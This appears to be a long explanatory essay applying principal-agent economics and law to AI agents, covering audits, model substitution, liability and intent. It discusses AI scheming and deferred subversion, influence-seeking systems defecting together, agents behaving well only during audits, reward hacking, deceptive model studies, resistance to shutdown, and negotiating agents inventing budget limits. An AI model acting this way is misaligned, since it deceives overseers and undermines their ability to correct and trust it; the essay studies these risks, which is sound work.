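Rauba and colleagues apply the economic categories of moral hazard and adverse selection to what safety researchers call scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its principal doesn't share. They consider the researchers' terms for two kinds of scheming, "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", unnecessary. In covert subversion, the system already acts against its principal's wishes and hides it, which they classify as moral hazard. In deferred subversion, the system behaves well until people trust it with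 more power, and only then pursues its own goal. They classify this as adverse selection because the system is concealing what kind of agent it is.

The classification depends on when the parties make their contract, since hidden type matters before it and hidden action after it. That moment is obvious in a car sale but not with a language model, which signs no contract. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating public deployment as the moment of contracting and admit that a full account is still missing. They also assume that the model has a goal to protect, which has to be tested by experiment.

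If the classification holds, the economists' remedies apply to machines too. For hidden action, they recommend monitoring and pay that depends on results. For hidden type, they recommend screening, which means offering terms that different types will respond to differently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield sketch a version for machines, based on Michael Spence's theory that education signals ability because able people find it less burdensome. If human intervention burdens a misaligned system more than an aligned one, they suggest, a system's willingness to ask for human input could be evidence of its alignment. They call such ideas speculative. Screening works only if the bad type finds the good type's behaviour too burdensome to copy, and a misaligned system that expects much more freedom after deployment might accept the burden and ask for input anyway.

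### An audit for a machine and for a person

In the goldmine example, the principal could see the result. Often it sees only the agent's report. Suppose the principal pays a reward w for each report of success. Honest work succeeds 2/3 of the time, and an honest agent admits its failures. A dishonest agent skips the work and reports success every time. The principal audits each report of success with probability p. An audit always exposes a false report, and the agent then gets nothing.

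Let c be what honest work costs the agent. Honesty pays on average (2/3)w − c, and a false report pays (1 − p)w. The agent is honest if

(2/3)w − c ≥ (1 − p)w, or p ≥ 1/3 + c/w.

A machine that is indifferent to effort has a c of zero, so the principal does not need to offer it the reward that a person with a cost of 100 requires.

| Reward | Audit rate needed for the machine | Audit rate needed for the person |
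|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33% | 100% |
| 300 | 33% | 67% |
| 600 | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 34% |

When the agent is a person, a principal can partly replace audits with a larger reward, because it makes the effort matter less. This doesn't work with the machine, since doubling the reward also doubles the gain from lying. The machine is still easier to keep honest at any given reward. But it needs audits even though it isn't lazy, because its pay depends on a report that it can produce without doing the work. In the goldmine, pay depended on the gold, so an agent who didn't mind effort caused no trouble.

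The 1/3 is the failure rate of honest work. An honest agent forgoes the reward whenever it fails, and the audits have to offset that loss. The machine would need no audits if honest work always succeeded, but would need them 90% of the time if it succeeded one time in ten. An indifferent machine therefore needs the most checking on hard tasks. Without audits, the agent always claims success, however small the bonus. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an AI agent that reports on its own work in the same way.

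The example assumes that the reward influences the machine. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, avoid this question by defining an agent as having an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. Under this definition, the 1/3 threshold applies to training, so a developer who rewards reports of success and audits fewer than a third of them will tend to produce a model that makes false reports. Su considers agents already in use, and holds that a reward or budget is an incentive only if it affects the agent's choices. Encouraging words in a prompt may not affect those choices. In 240 runs with two models, Su found that such words had no detectable effect on how often the agent succeeded.

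The example also leaves out penalties. Agarwal and colleagues give a more general rule, using a model borrowed from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. The audit rate must be at least the gain from misbehaving divided by the difference in reward between passing and getting caught. For the indifferent machine, the gain is w/3 and the difference is w, which gives 1/3 again. A penalty equal to the reward would double the difference and halve the necessary rate to 1/6.

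Heavier penalties do not necessarily reduce misconduct, because whoever carries out the audits also responds to incentives. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor is a second AI system that gains reward for catching misconduct and loses reward for each audit and for flagging good work. If the first system nearly always behaves, the auditor loses more by auditing than it gains, so it stops, and the first system can again gain from misconduct. At equilibrium, a heavier penalty lowers the audit rate but leaves the amount of misconduct unchanged, because that amount depends only on the auditor's rewards.

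Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both systems' rewards during training. They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one agent writing code and the other checking it. The method cut hallucinations, meaning confident wrong answers, by as much as 52% compared with their best alternatives. When they trained the coder alone, it learned to decline almost every problem, a failure the method avoided. This is some of the better evidence that the economics of deterrence is useful for machines, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task. The developer could also rewrite the agents' rewards at will, which no employer can do to an employee.

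The cost of audits matters too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who can pay to inspect an AI provider's output more closely. In one of its cases, good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1, but the user can confirm it only by spending another 1. The user gains nothing, even though the work is worth more than it costs to produce.

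In theory, random audits solve this problem implausibly well. Suppose the principal in the example audited only 1% of reports, paid 15,000 for each report that passed and paid nothing for the rest. An honest person would earn 100 on average, just enough to cover the effort, and a liar would earn nothing. The principal could keep cutting the audit rate and raising the prize until audits cost almost nothing. Saig and colleagues regard this result as unrealistic and show that it disappears if the principal cannot commit to an audit rate in advance, or if work that passes inspection cannot earn more than uninspected work. The original example satisfies the second restriction, since an honest report earns w whether or not it is audited.

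### A secret choice of model

Saig and colleagues were motivated by the worry that AI providers may charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) analyse a contractor who chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. Tokens are the units of text in which providers measure and bill for a model's work. The client sees how many answers are right, but not which model was used or how many tokens. Paying by the token would reward the contractor for using more tokens than necessary, so the client instead offers a share α of the value of the answers.

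Running a model for longer improves its answers, but by less and less. Sreenivas and Larson write accuracy as

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where x is the number of tokens, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs c, the contractor maximises αq − cx and buys

x = (1/k) · ln(αMk/c)

tokens, or none if the share is too small to cover the cost of starting. A larger share buys more effort. It can also change the contractor's choice of model, and that happens abruptly, at a particular share where the better model's extra accuracy starts to justify its price.

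Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models, after adding a fixed number of tokens that a model uses before it produces any correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller of two Llama models could reach 50% accuracy and the larger 82%. They set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller's and calculated that the contractor would switch at a share of about 37%.

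In their fitted curves, the best share to offer a contractor who will use the small model is about 14%. The contractor then gets about 43% of the answers right, and the client keeps 37 out of a possible 100. At a share of 37%, accuracy jumps to about 70%, and the client keeps roughly 45 despite giving up a much larger share. A client who raised the share only to 30% would pay more for the same small model and end up worse off than at 14%.

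Sreenivas and Larson tested whether anyone would find these terms in practice by putting a simple learning program in the contractor's place and letting it try different models and budgets for 2,000 rounds. The program switched to the larger Llama model at a share of 41%, close to the predicted point. It also switched close to the predicted point for most other pairs of models. A second program, in the client's place, settled on a share close to the theoretical best.

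This shows that trial and error can find the best terms. It is weaker evidence of how a language model would behave as the contractor, because the programs maximise reward by design. When Sreenivas and Larson gave the decision to a much stronger language model, its choice of model broadly matched the theory, but its token budget did not. Their main analysis also assumes that the client can check answers for free.

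The economic model transfers easily here because the contractor's cost is a computing bill, and someone has to pay for the tokens whether the contractor is a firm or a program spending a firm's money. But for the same reason, the example gives little support to the idea that machines are agents with interests. The interest here belongs to the firm, as it belonged to the developer in Yoo and Giannetti's model.

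### Where economic models may mispredict machines

Critics of economics have long complained that people don't maximise utility. Rauba and colleagues think this objection is weaker for machines, because engineers train AI agents to optimise an objective. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept that optimisation is the basis of both economics and AI, and cite experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would. But they resist simply replacing people with machines in existing models.

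Hadfield and Koh's main point is that a machine can be an optimiser without anyone knowing what it is optimising. In one experiment they mention, researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model began to give vicious advice on unrelated subjects, and suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. An economist who knew only the reward for bad code would not have predicted that. Hadfield and Koh add that other researchers have questioned whether language models have stable preferences at all, and that hardly anyone has studied whether they have stable beliefs. The incentive constraint depends on both. Some of their evidence came from models that are now old, and they warned that it might not hold for later ones.

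Hadfield and Koh also point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers may be able to give AI agents reward functions that rule out shirking. Monitoring would then be unnecessary, which would weaken one of the main limits on the size of firms. In the audit example, however, removing the dislike of work took the person's 100/w out of the condition and left the 1/3. This suggests that a firm staffed by machines with no dislike of work would still need auditors wherever it rewarded reports it couldn't otherwise check. Hadfield and Koh also say that opacity may make AI agents harder for people to control.

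Economists usually take the agent's preferences as given and ask what contract suits them, but with a machine, somebody also chooses the preferences. Hadfield and Koh give the example of bargaining, where it helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. People can do this only to a degree, because they have to pick from existing negotiators. If both sides could design their negotiators, each might choose one so stubborn that deals worth making fell through.

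Machines can also have features that the usual models leave out. Some might read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, which would let them make commitments that people could not credibly make. Others might choose what to remember. And if a firm runs a thousand copies of one agent, their mistakes don't average out as those of a thousand employees might. An economist could build any of these features into a model, but would first have to know that they mattered.

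### The dispute over catastrophic failure

Whether we can trust existing theory to apply to machines matters most when the possible losses are very large. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of the future to AI systems, and the economist Robin Hanson replied that principal-agent research did not support this scenario.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes AI failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, but not correspondingly better at pursuing the goals they care about. Police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. People correct the measures for a time, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. Each step looks like an ordinary agency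 problem, as Christiano says.

In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would do well in training because good performance is an effective way to gain influence. They make themselves useful for as long as doing so gains them influence. Then, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, many of them stop cooperating at once and people cannot recover. Christiano thought it very plausible that such systems would arise by default, but did not know how common they would be.

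*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) treated this as a claim about agency rents. Hanson expected the losses from imperfect delegation to grow roughly in proportion to its benefits. If an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10 of it, an agent twice as productive might produce 200 and the principal lose 20, which still leaves the principal much better off. Hanson argued that Christiano would be right only if the losses outgrew the gains so much that people ended up worse off than before, and that nothing in the very large principal-agent literature suggested this. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, and still find modest rents. Hanson also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer advisers. He concluded that the burden of argument lay with those who thought AI was different.

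Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where institutions punish serious betrayal, so Hanson was implicitly assuming that institutions would restrain powerful AI too.

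Armstrong chose these cases because they ended badly. A commenter on the post pointed out that the relevant comparison is whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. If they don't, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not explain why these rulers were deposed.

Hanson's point about perfect rationality is weaker than it looks. The miner in the goldmine example is perfectly rational too, but he can only work hard or take it easy. Making him cleverer wouldn't change anything, because in the model he can't forge the assay or take over the mine. If smart agents do limited damage in such models, that is largely because of what the modeller allowed them to do. Hanson also lists hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate among the things that make agency harder, and both could plausibly get worse with machines.

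In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined what principal-agent research could contribute to the dispute. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents for a long time, and the main harm would come later, from how they used the influence they had built up. Economists measure how much an agent extracts from a job but have little to say about how it spends the proceeds. If an employee saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the harm to her does not count as agency rent. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature does not contradict Christiano's scenario but offers little evidence about how likely it is. They still thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, given how Christiano had written the original.

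They also considered the older fear that a powerful AI system will do something disastrous that nobody had thought of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that fixes the acidity of the oceans with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Nearly all principal-agent models exclude this possibility because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Economists have written a few models without that assumption, but in those the disaster follows almost directly from supposing that the principal has overlooked something. The main question is whether people will in fact overlook such an action, and economists cannot answer it with a model.

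Carlier and Davidson had further doubts about applying the existing results. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Small differences in assumptions often completely change results in this field, so a finding about managers may not carry over to machines. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson worried less about this than Armstrong did, because they expected people to stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to an agreement.

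They were more hopeful about using the theory to estimate how large a machine's rents might be. More complex tasks and weaker monitoring would tend to raise these rents, while competition would tend to lower them, because copying an AI system is far easier than training another skilled worker. In the goldmine example, the miner earned a rent only because he had no savings to stake. A machine agent usually has no savings either, but it is also usually unpaid, and any rent it earns goes to its owner unless it can keep something for itself, such as money or computing time.

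## Why controls designed for people may fail on machines

A machine that keeps nothing for itself is cheap to employ, but its principal has nothing to offer it or take away from it. For this reason, although Kolt agrees that the problems of delegation carry over to machines, he is less confident than Rauba and colleagues that the economists' tools will work. A principal can influence a human agent through incentives before the work starts, monitoring while it goes on, and enforcement afterwards. Kolt doubts that any of the three has a simple counterpart for machines.

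### Pay and penalties

Incentives give a person a selfish reason to serve someone else. A chief executive who owns shares gains when the other shareholders do, and an adviser who might have to pay damages for disloyalty has a reason to stay loyal. Shares would not motivate a machine agent unless someone had first made it want them.

Legal penalties may also fail to deter machines. In *Remedies for Robots*, a study of what courts can usefully order when a robot causes harm, Lemley and Casey (2019) observe that robots maximise whatever people program them to maximise, which often isn't money. A parole algorithm might minimise reoffending, and a surgical robot might maximise the success of the operation while ignoring later side effects. A legal penalty will deter such a system only if someone has written the penalty into its algorithm.

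Suppose the software in a driverless car picks the quickest route. The road past a school saves four minutes but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, for which a court would award $500,000. The extra risk costs an average of $5 in damages. Software that counts only minutes takes the school road, and would still take it if the award were $50 million. Suppose instead that the manufacturer programs the software to value a minute at $2 and to subtract expected damages. The time saved is worth $8, so the car still passes the school. If courts doubled their awards, the extra risk would cost $10 and the car would avoid the school, but only after someone at the manufacturer had updated the award figure in the software.

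The law can therefore deter the machine only through the people behind it, and Lemley and Casey describe several ways this can fail. A company won't adjust its software if it expects someone else to pay, which is easy to believe when component makers, programmers, owners and users all contributed to the result. Even a company that expects to pay has to list the possible harms in advance, estimate how likely each one is, and guess what a jury would award. Its engineers may resent interference from the legal department. Customers might also refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice its driver to save a pedestrian, and the lost sales could cost the company more than the damages it avoided.

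Deterrence also works imperfectly on people, because they care about more than money and can't always pay. Lemley and Casey think robots differ in that their code alone determines whether they can be deterred.

That wording fits the systems of 2019 better than today's language-model agents. Nobody codes a price for accidents into a language model, but the model has learned from a lot of text about fines and lawsuits, and its instructions can mention them. Training or instructions must then make the penalty affect what the model does, and only experiments can show whether they do.

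If designers build the penalty into a robot, Lemley and Casey think deterrence could work better than it does on people. In Becker's theory of crime, rare but heavy punishment is preferable because it saves on detection. A 10% chance of ten years in prison might deter people as well as the certainty of one year, but it seems unfair to the few who are caught. A robot could multiply the penalty by its probability, and few people would mind if one robot fared worse than another. The programmers would still need to know how much misconduct goes undetected, which is hard to estimate for a new technology.

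### A machine with money of its own

The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, argues that making machines care about money would be a self-defeating solution. A program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, so its designers would have created the problem that agency law exists to prevent.

In the goldmine example, a machine that minded neither effort nor money would have no reason to shirk or steal. If its designers made it value money, it would work hard for a tiny bonus, but it would also have a reason to steal the gold. Kolt similarly argues that a machine that valued its freedom might respond to the threat of prison, but would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

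Oliver argues convincingly against giving a machine wealth to protect. His argument doesn't apply to the car that counts expected damages, because that car owns nothing and has no use for money. Designers can make a machine sensitive to the harm it causes without giving it interests of its own, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed with a negative weight on wrongful actions. Designers would still have to get the weights right, which is the problem of incomplete objectives again. The argument also doesn't rule out a machine that merely holds assets. A program could control a fund for compensating victims and be indifferent to the fund's size.

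### Motivation and competence

Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem. Human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, as when a chief executive puts personal gain ahead of the shareholders' interests. Kolt says machine agents often cause harm because they can't do the job, particularly when it differs from anything in their training data. For example, a machine customer-service agent may misstate the company's policy when it faces an unfamiliar case, and a financial incentive would not prevent that mistake.

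The goldmine example supports the claim that incentives do little to remedy incompetence. The miner needed a bonus of 300 because effort cost him 100 and raised his chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3. The required bonus is 100 divided by the increase in that chance. If he were so unskilled that effort raised it by only 1/10, from 1/3 to 13/30, he would need a bonus of 1,000. The principal would then pay about 433 on average to gain an extra 150. If effort made no difference, no bonus would be large enough.

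But that calculation is the same for a person. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that John Hendry made a similar observation about human agents in a 2002 article on "honest incompetence". A bookkeeper who misunderstands a new tax rule will get the figures wrong however loyal she is. When the principal can't see that an agent lacks skill, economists call it a problem of hidden type, and the usual response is to test or screen candidates rather than pay them more.

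The description of machines is also out of date. One of Kolt's examples is AutoGPT, an early and not very reliable agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Kolt also writes that agents could not yet arrange an entire overseas holiday by themselves. Agents in late 2026 are much more capable, and Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Such agents still make mistakes, but lack of skill is now a less convincing general explanation for the harm they do.

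Greater skill can make matters worse. Kolt cites research by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that more capable agents often exploited flaws in their reward functions. These agents scored higher than less capable ones on the reward they were trained on, but lower on what the designers wanted. They were good at pursuing the wrong objective, and they were not disloyal in the way the chief executive is, because they sought no private gain. Neither a bonus nor more skill would have corrected the problem.

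Kolt describes this problem elsewhere in the article and reports limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest. The contrast between human motivation and machine competence is therefore best read as a rough account of where early systems went wrong, and it gives little guidance about competent ones.

### Monitoring at machine speed

Employers supervise their staff and review their performance, and shareholders rely on financial audits. None of this gives the principal complete information. A company that hires an outside engineer because it has no engineers of its own may be unable to tell whether she followed the safety standards. A client may be unable to judge an investment adviser's decision when it is made, because the necessary information doesn't exist yet.

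Kolt expects machines to make these difficulties worse. They can act too fast for a person to follow, and the owner of one trained system can run any number of copies, which may deal with billions of people. Users may also give them broad tasks, such as running an online shop, in which good decisions are hard to recognise. Because machines sometimes do things that no person would have thought of, a supervisor may not know what to look for. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too quickly for people to intervene, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want.

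Many proposals nevertheless rely on a human overseer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom Kolt quotes, point out that it is circular to ask people to check systems meant to outperform them. However, Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, describe two studies with opposite results. In one, neural networks classified images of suspected skin cancers better than dermatologists, but combining the two sets of judgements was more accurate still. In the other, a machine was better than people at detecting deceptive statements, and letting people overrule it made the results worse. A human check presumably helps when the person notices things the machine misses, and does harm when the person is merely overconfident.

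Other AI systems could do the monitoring instead, since they can keep pace with AI agents. People already monitor one another in a similar way, as when the authorities reward citizens who report crimes. Kolt warns that an AI monitor has the same weaknesses as the agent it watches. If monitoring led people to trust AI agents more, a failure of the monitors would also do more damage. Even a perfect monitor only detects misconduct, and someone still has to respond to it.

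### Dismissal, fines, prison and reputation

A principal can dismiss a human agent, and the prospect of dismissal helps to keep the agent honest. The principal can also switch off a machine, but Kolt notes that a capable machine might resist, and that switching it off may be expensive if the business depends on it. Dismissing an employee can be expensive for the same reason. If the machine has created further agents to help with its task, the principal may have to stop those too. More importantly, switching off a machine prevents it from repeating the harm, but the prospect of being switched off does not deter it unless it already prefers to keep running.

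Fines and prison have no obvious effect on an agent that values neither money nor freedom. Kolt, citing Lawrence Solum, acknowledges that corporations pose a similar problem. Nobody can imprison a corporation, but a fine can still influence it because its owners and managers care about the loss. Reputation may also work indirectly, because a machine's maker can worry about bad publicity even if the machine feels no shame. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira suggest that makers might train their systems to take reputation into account.

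Some legal remedies lose part of their force against machines because they depend on human psychology. A court can order a wrongdoer to hand over all the profits from the wrong, even if they exceed the victim's loss. Lemley and Casey think this may deter people more than compensatory damages do, even when the damages are higher, because losing the whole gain has a psychological effect. They see little reason to expect the same of a robot. Any payment that made the wrong unprofitable would deter a profit-maximising program equally well.

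For a driverless car to weigh the risk of killing someone, its manufacturer may have to put a dollar figure on a human life and write it into the software. US federal agencies routinely use such figures, generally between about $6 million and $9 million. But juries have punished companies for making these calculations explicitly, because putting a price on a life seems callous. Unless the manufacturer includes the figure, the law may not affect the car's decisions, but including it may lead a jury to award punitive damages. If the programmers add those damages to the calculation, the software will overestimate the cost of an accident and make worse decisions.

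Peter Asaro, whom Lemley and Casey quote, argues that punishing a person for misbehaving is essentially the same as fixing a machine, since punishment is only "a clumsy, external way of modifying the utility function". If he is right, it matters less that machines don't respond to punishment, because their makers can change them directly.

### Where machines are easier to supervise

A machine's developer has several advantages over an employer, including the power to change the agent directly. An employer can train a careless driver but can't be sure the lesson will last. A developer can retrain the driving software, test whether the change worked, and install the new version in every car, although any mistake in that version will also reach every car.

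Machines can also keep better records. Kolt notes that designers can make AI agents log their activities automatically and in detail. After a crash, a driverless car's recordings are likely to be more reliable than a witness's memory, and Lemley and Casey add that such recordings leave the parties less room to lie. A lawyer can't cross-examine the car about why it acted as it did, but the court may not need that explanation to establish what happened.

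Developers can inspect a machine in ways that no one can inspect a person. They know how they built it and what data they trained it on, and they can often read the reasoning it writes before acting. Dowding and Taylor observe that a company could open its code and data to a trusted auditor while keeping them secret from everyone else. A human agent can't give an auditor that kind of access to her mind, even if she wants to. In practice, inspection reveals less than this suggests because, as described earlier, the machine's parameters are opaque and its explanations are unreliable.

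The ability to experiment on machine agents may be a greater advantage. An employer learns about a job candidate from an interview and a few references, whereas a developer can put the same model through thousands of simulated situations before anyone relies on it. Researchers can even create bad agents on purpose, which no company could do with its staff. Kolt cites a study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively to test whether standard safety methods would remove the deception.

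Lemley and Casey suggest that courts could judge a robot by how safe it is relative to others of its kind. Regulators might even shut down the worst 10% in each category every year, a policy few people would accept for human drivers.

These advantages mostly belong to the developer. A traveller who asks an AI agent to book a flight can't retrain it or test it on a thousand made-up trips, and she probably won't read its logs. Outside researchers are not much better placed because, as Kolt reports, the leading companies disclose little about how they design and test their systems. Kolt's doubts about monitoring therefore apply most strongly to ordinary users.

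### Trust without understanding

Dowding and Taylor consider what such users can do. They study harm to people who choose to use an algorithm, for example when it recommends the wrong films or products, but not harm to outsiders. They assume that an algorithm pursues an objective but does not form or deliberately hide preferences of its own.

Drawing on work by Burrell (2016), they distinguish three reasons why users can't see what an algorithm is doing:

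- **Secrecy.** Companies hide the details, either from competitors or from people who would exploit them, such as senders of spam.
- **Lack of training.** Most users could not understand the code if they saw it, just as most drivers can't follow what a mechanic does to their engine.
- **Complexity.** A large model is too complicated even for its designers to follow. Dowding and Taylor give the example of ChatGPT, which they describe as performing some 175 billion calculations to choose each word, far more than an engineer could check.

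Secrecy and lack of training produce the information asymmetry that economists usually study, in which one party knows what the other doesn't, but complexity can leave both parties ignorant. Suppose a viewer thinks she likes action films, while the system has learned that she picks films with pictures of flames and smoke. Both descriptions fit nearly everything she has watched. When the catalogue grows, the system may offer her documentaries about forest fires. Neither she nor the company knows that its model of her taste is wrong, and the system isn't shirking or exploiting her.

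A company can exploit its customers' ignorance. An online shop, for example, might steer customers towards products with a higher mark-up, and a customer who got a poor recommendation could not easily tell whether the cause was greed or error.

Dowding and Taylor conclude that users should rely more on the institutions around an algorithm and less on understanding the algorithm itself. People who buy coffee from a stranger rely on food-safety rules, fair-trading laws and competition from other cafés rather than investigating the barista. Auditors, reviewers and certification bodies can provide similar assurance about algorithms, often as a simple pass or fail.

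The comparison is imperfect because experts understand coffee machines, and even aircraft, far better than anyone understands a large AI model. Dowding and Taylor reply that an expert can evaluate something without understanding how it works. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent American employers fictional résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Employers were 50% more likely to invite applicants to an interview if they had stereotypically white names than if they had stereotypically black ones. The researchers didn't need to know how any employer made its decisions. Auditors can vary the inputs to an algorithm in the same way. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), for instance, found that commercial facial-recognition software was less accurate for women and for people with darker skin.

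Users would also need several algorithms to choose from, so that they could learn from other people's experience or see what a rival system would have recommended. Dowding and Taylor think governments could help by requiring companies to publish basic performance figures and give auditors access. They don't present this as a complete solution, since a general rating is a poor guide to whether an algorithm suits one person's tastes, and good institutions take time to develop.

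Dowding and Taylor's proposal for audits suits a film recommender better than the agents Kolt has in mind. The résumé study worked because employers could not tell the false applications from the real ones. An AI agent that recognised an audit could behave well until it was over. Dowding and Taylor exclude this possibility by assuming that algorithms don't hide their preferences. They also expect much of the demand for audits to come from users, who will pay for information that helps them choose. The cyclist in the earlier example is not a customer of the company that makes the delivery software, so a market for advice to its users would give him little protection.

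## Treating machine conduct as intentional, or the machine as liable

The cyclist would have to rely on the courts. Three proposals would have courts take the software's own conduct more seriously than Ayres and Balkin do. Gervais and Nay (*The Phantom Agent*, 2026) would let courts treat that conduct as intentional but hold only people liable for it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (*Law-Following AI*, 2025) would place legal duties on the software without giving it any rights. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (*How to Count AIs*, 2026) would go furthest and let the cyclist sue a company that the software itself runs.

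### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay start from how courts already handle human intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale anyway, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes on electronic commerce allow two programs to form a contract that no human has looked at, and the decision to put the program into use counts as the intent. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company or by combining what several employees knew.

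Gervais and Nay conclude from cases like these that intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never just a description of someone's inner state. The philosopher John Searle argued that any meaning in a computer's states comes from its designers. Gervais and Nay reply that this makes no difference in law, because a company's intent also comes from others.

They distinguish status, attribution and governance. Status concerns whether the machine is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whose act something was and whether to treat it as intentional. Governance covers ways to manage risk and compensate victims, such as regulation and insurance. A court can attribute a chatbot's words to the company that runs it without deciding that the chatbot is a person, and a legislature can require insurance without settling status or attribution.

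Gervais and Nay argue that attribution is narrower than personhood. Personhood brings a bundle of consequences at once, whereas a court can treat conduct as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. Attribution also assigns the conduct to a human or a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that recommending a video was expressive conduct, and it attributed that conduct to TikTok rather than to its algorithm.

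They would have courts weigh five factors:

- how far the machine chose its own means, without a human directing it as it worked
- whether it kept to its goal and adapted when it met obstacles
- whether its designers built it to win people's trust or affection
- how hard it is, even for its designers, to reconstruct why it acted
- whether it worked in a high-risk field such as medicine, or with vulnerable people such as the teenager in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

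Only the first two have much to do with purpose. Nobody being able to explain a machine's conduct doesn't make it more deliberate, although it may be a good reason to require less proof from the victim. Gervais and Nay can accept this, since they regard intent as a tool. But "intentional" then comes close to meaning that somebody ought to pay, and a court could often get the same result by presuming negligence. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of denying that machines can have intentions, but the two pairs are closer than this suggests, since Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs and hold people responsible.

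The label does have one practical use, which is to counter a developer, deployer or user who blames the machine's autonomy for what went wrong. Under agency law, a principal who delegates more discretion generally bears more of the risk, and Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to machines. Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that builds AI agents for legal and compliance work, and so has a commercial interest in how the law treats them.

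### Two experiments on machine purpose

Courts usually infer a person's intent from conduct, so Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave in ways that support such an inference. In the first experiment, an agent had to build a web server with a login system. While it worked, the test environment introduced up to four kinds of fault: missing software, denied file permissions, network ports already in use and corrupted settings. The order and severity of the faults varied across fifty trials.

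The agent hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. Instead it tried another approach, sometimes switching to a different programming language. It never replaced the task with a different one, even when it gave up. It finished more often with all four faults present than with mild ones, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start over. In several abandoned trials, it had already written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run.

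Zero cases in fifty is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The larger difficulty is that the experiment shows an agent sticking to a harmless goal that a user had given it, while the dispute in a lawsuit would usually be about whether the agent aimed at the harm or knew that harm would follow. A machine can persistently pursue a harmless goal and still hurt someone by accident.

The second experiment is more relevant to what a court would want to know. Two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to cut costs, stay flexible and obtain the source code, and the other to raise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a script. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted rounds, and the agreements included terms that were in neither set of instructions. The agents also opened with extreme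 demands and invented budget limits without being told to.

Gervais and Nay regard this deception as a predictable by-product of strategic optimisation. The agents may instead have been imitating the many human negotiations in their training data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. These experiments are better evidence that deployers should expect deception than that machines intend it. Which explanation is right may not matter for the company that deploys such an agent. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that knows its negotiating agent is likely to bluff will find it harder to claim that it didn't expect a false statement.

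Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, in controlled settings that do not represent all AI systems. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human direction. They present this as further evidence of machine autonomy, but it is also a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

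### The intention quotient

Gervais and Nay do not say how much persistence is enough. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, proposed a way to put a number on it. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which is a list of possible states, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For an event such as a collision, they calculate three probabilities from a given state. P_max is the probability if the agent does everything it can to cause the collision, P_min is the probability if it does everything it can to avoid one, and P_agent is the probability given how it actually behaves. The intention quotient is

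ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If the worst driving would cause a collision 90% of the time, the best driving 10% and the car's actual driving 70%, the quotient is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. When this scope is small, the quotient means little. The score for a whole sequence of events is an average of the quotients that gives more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

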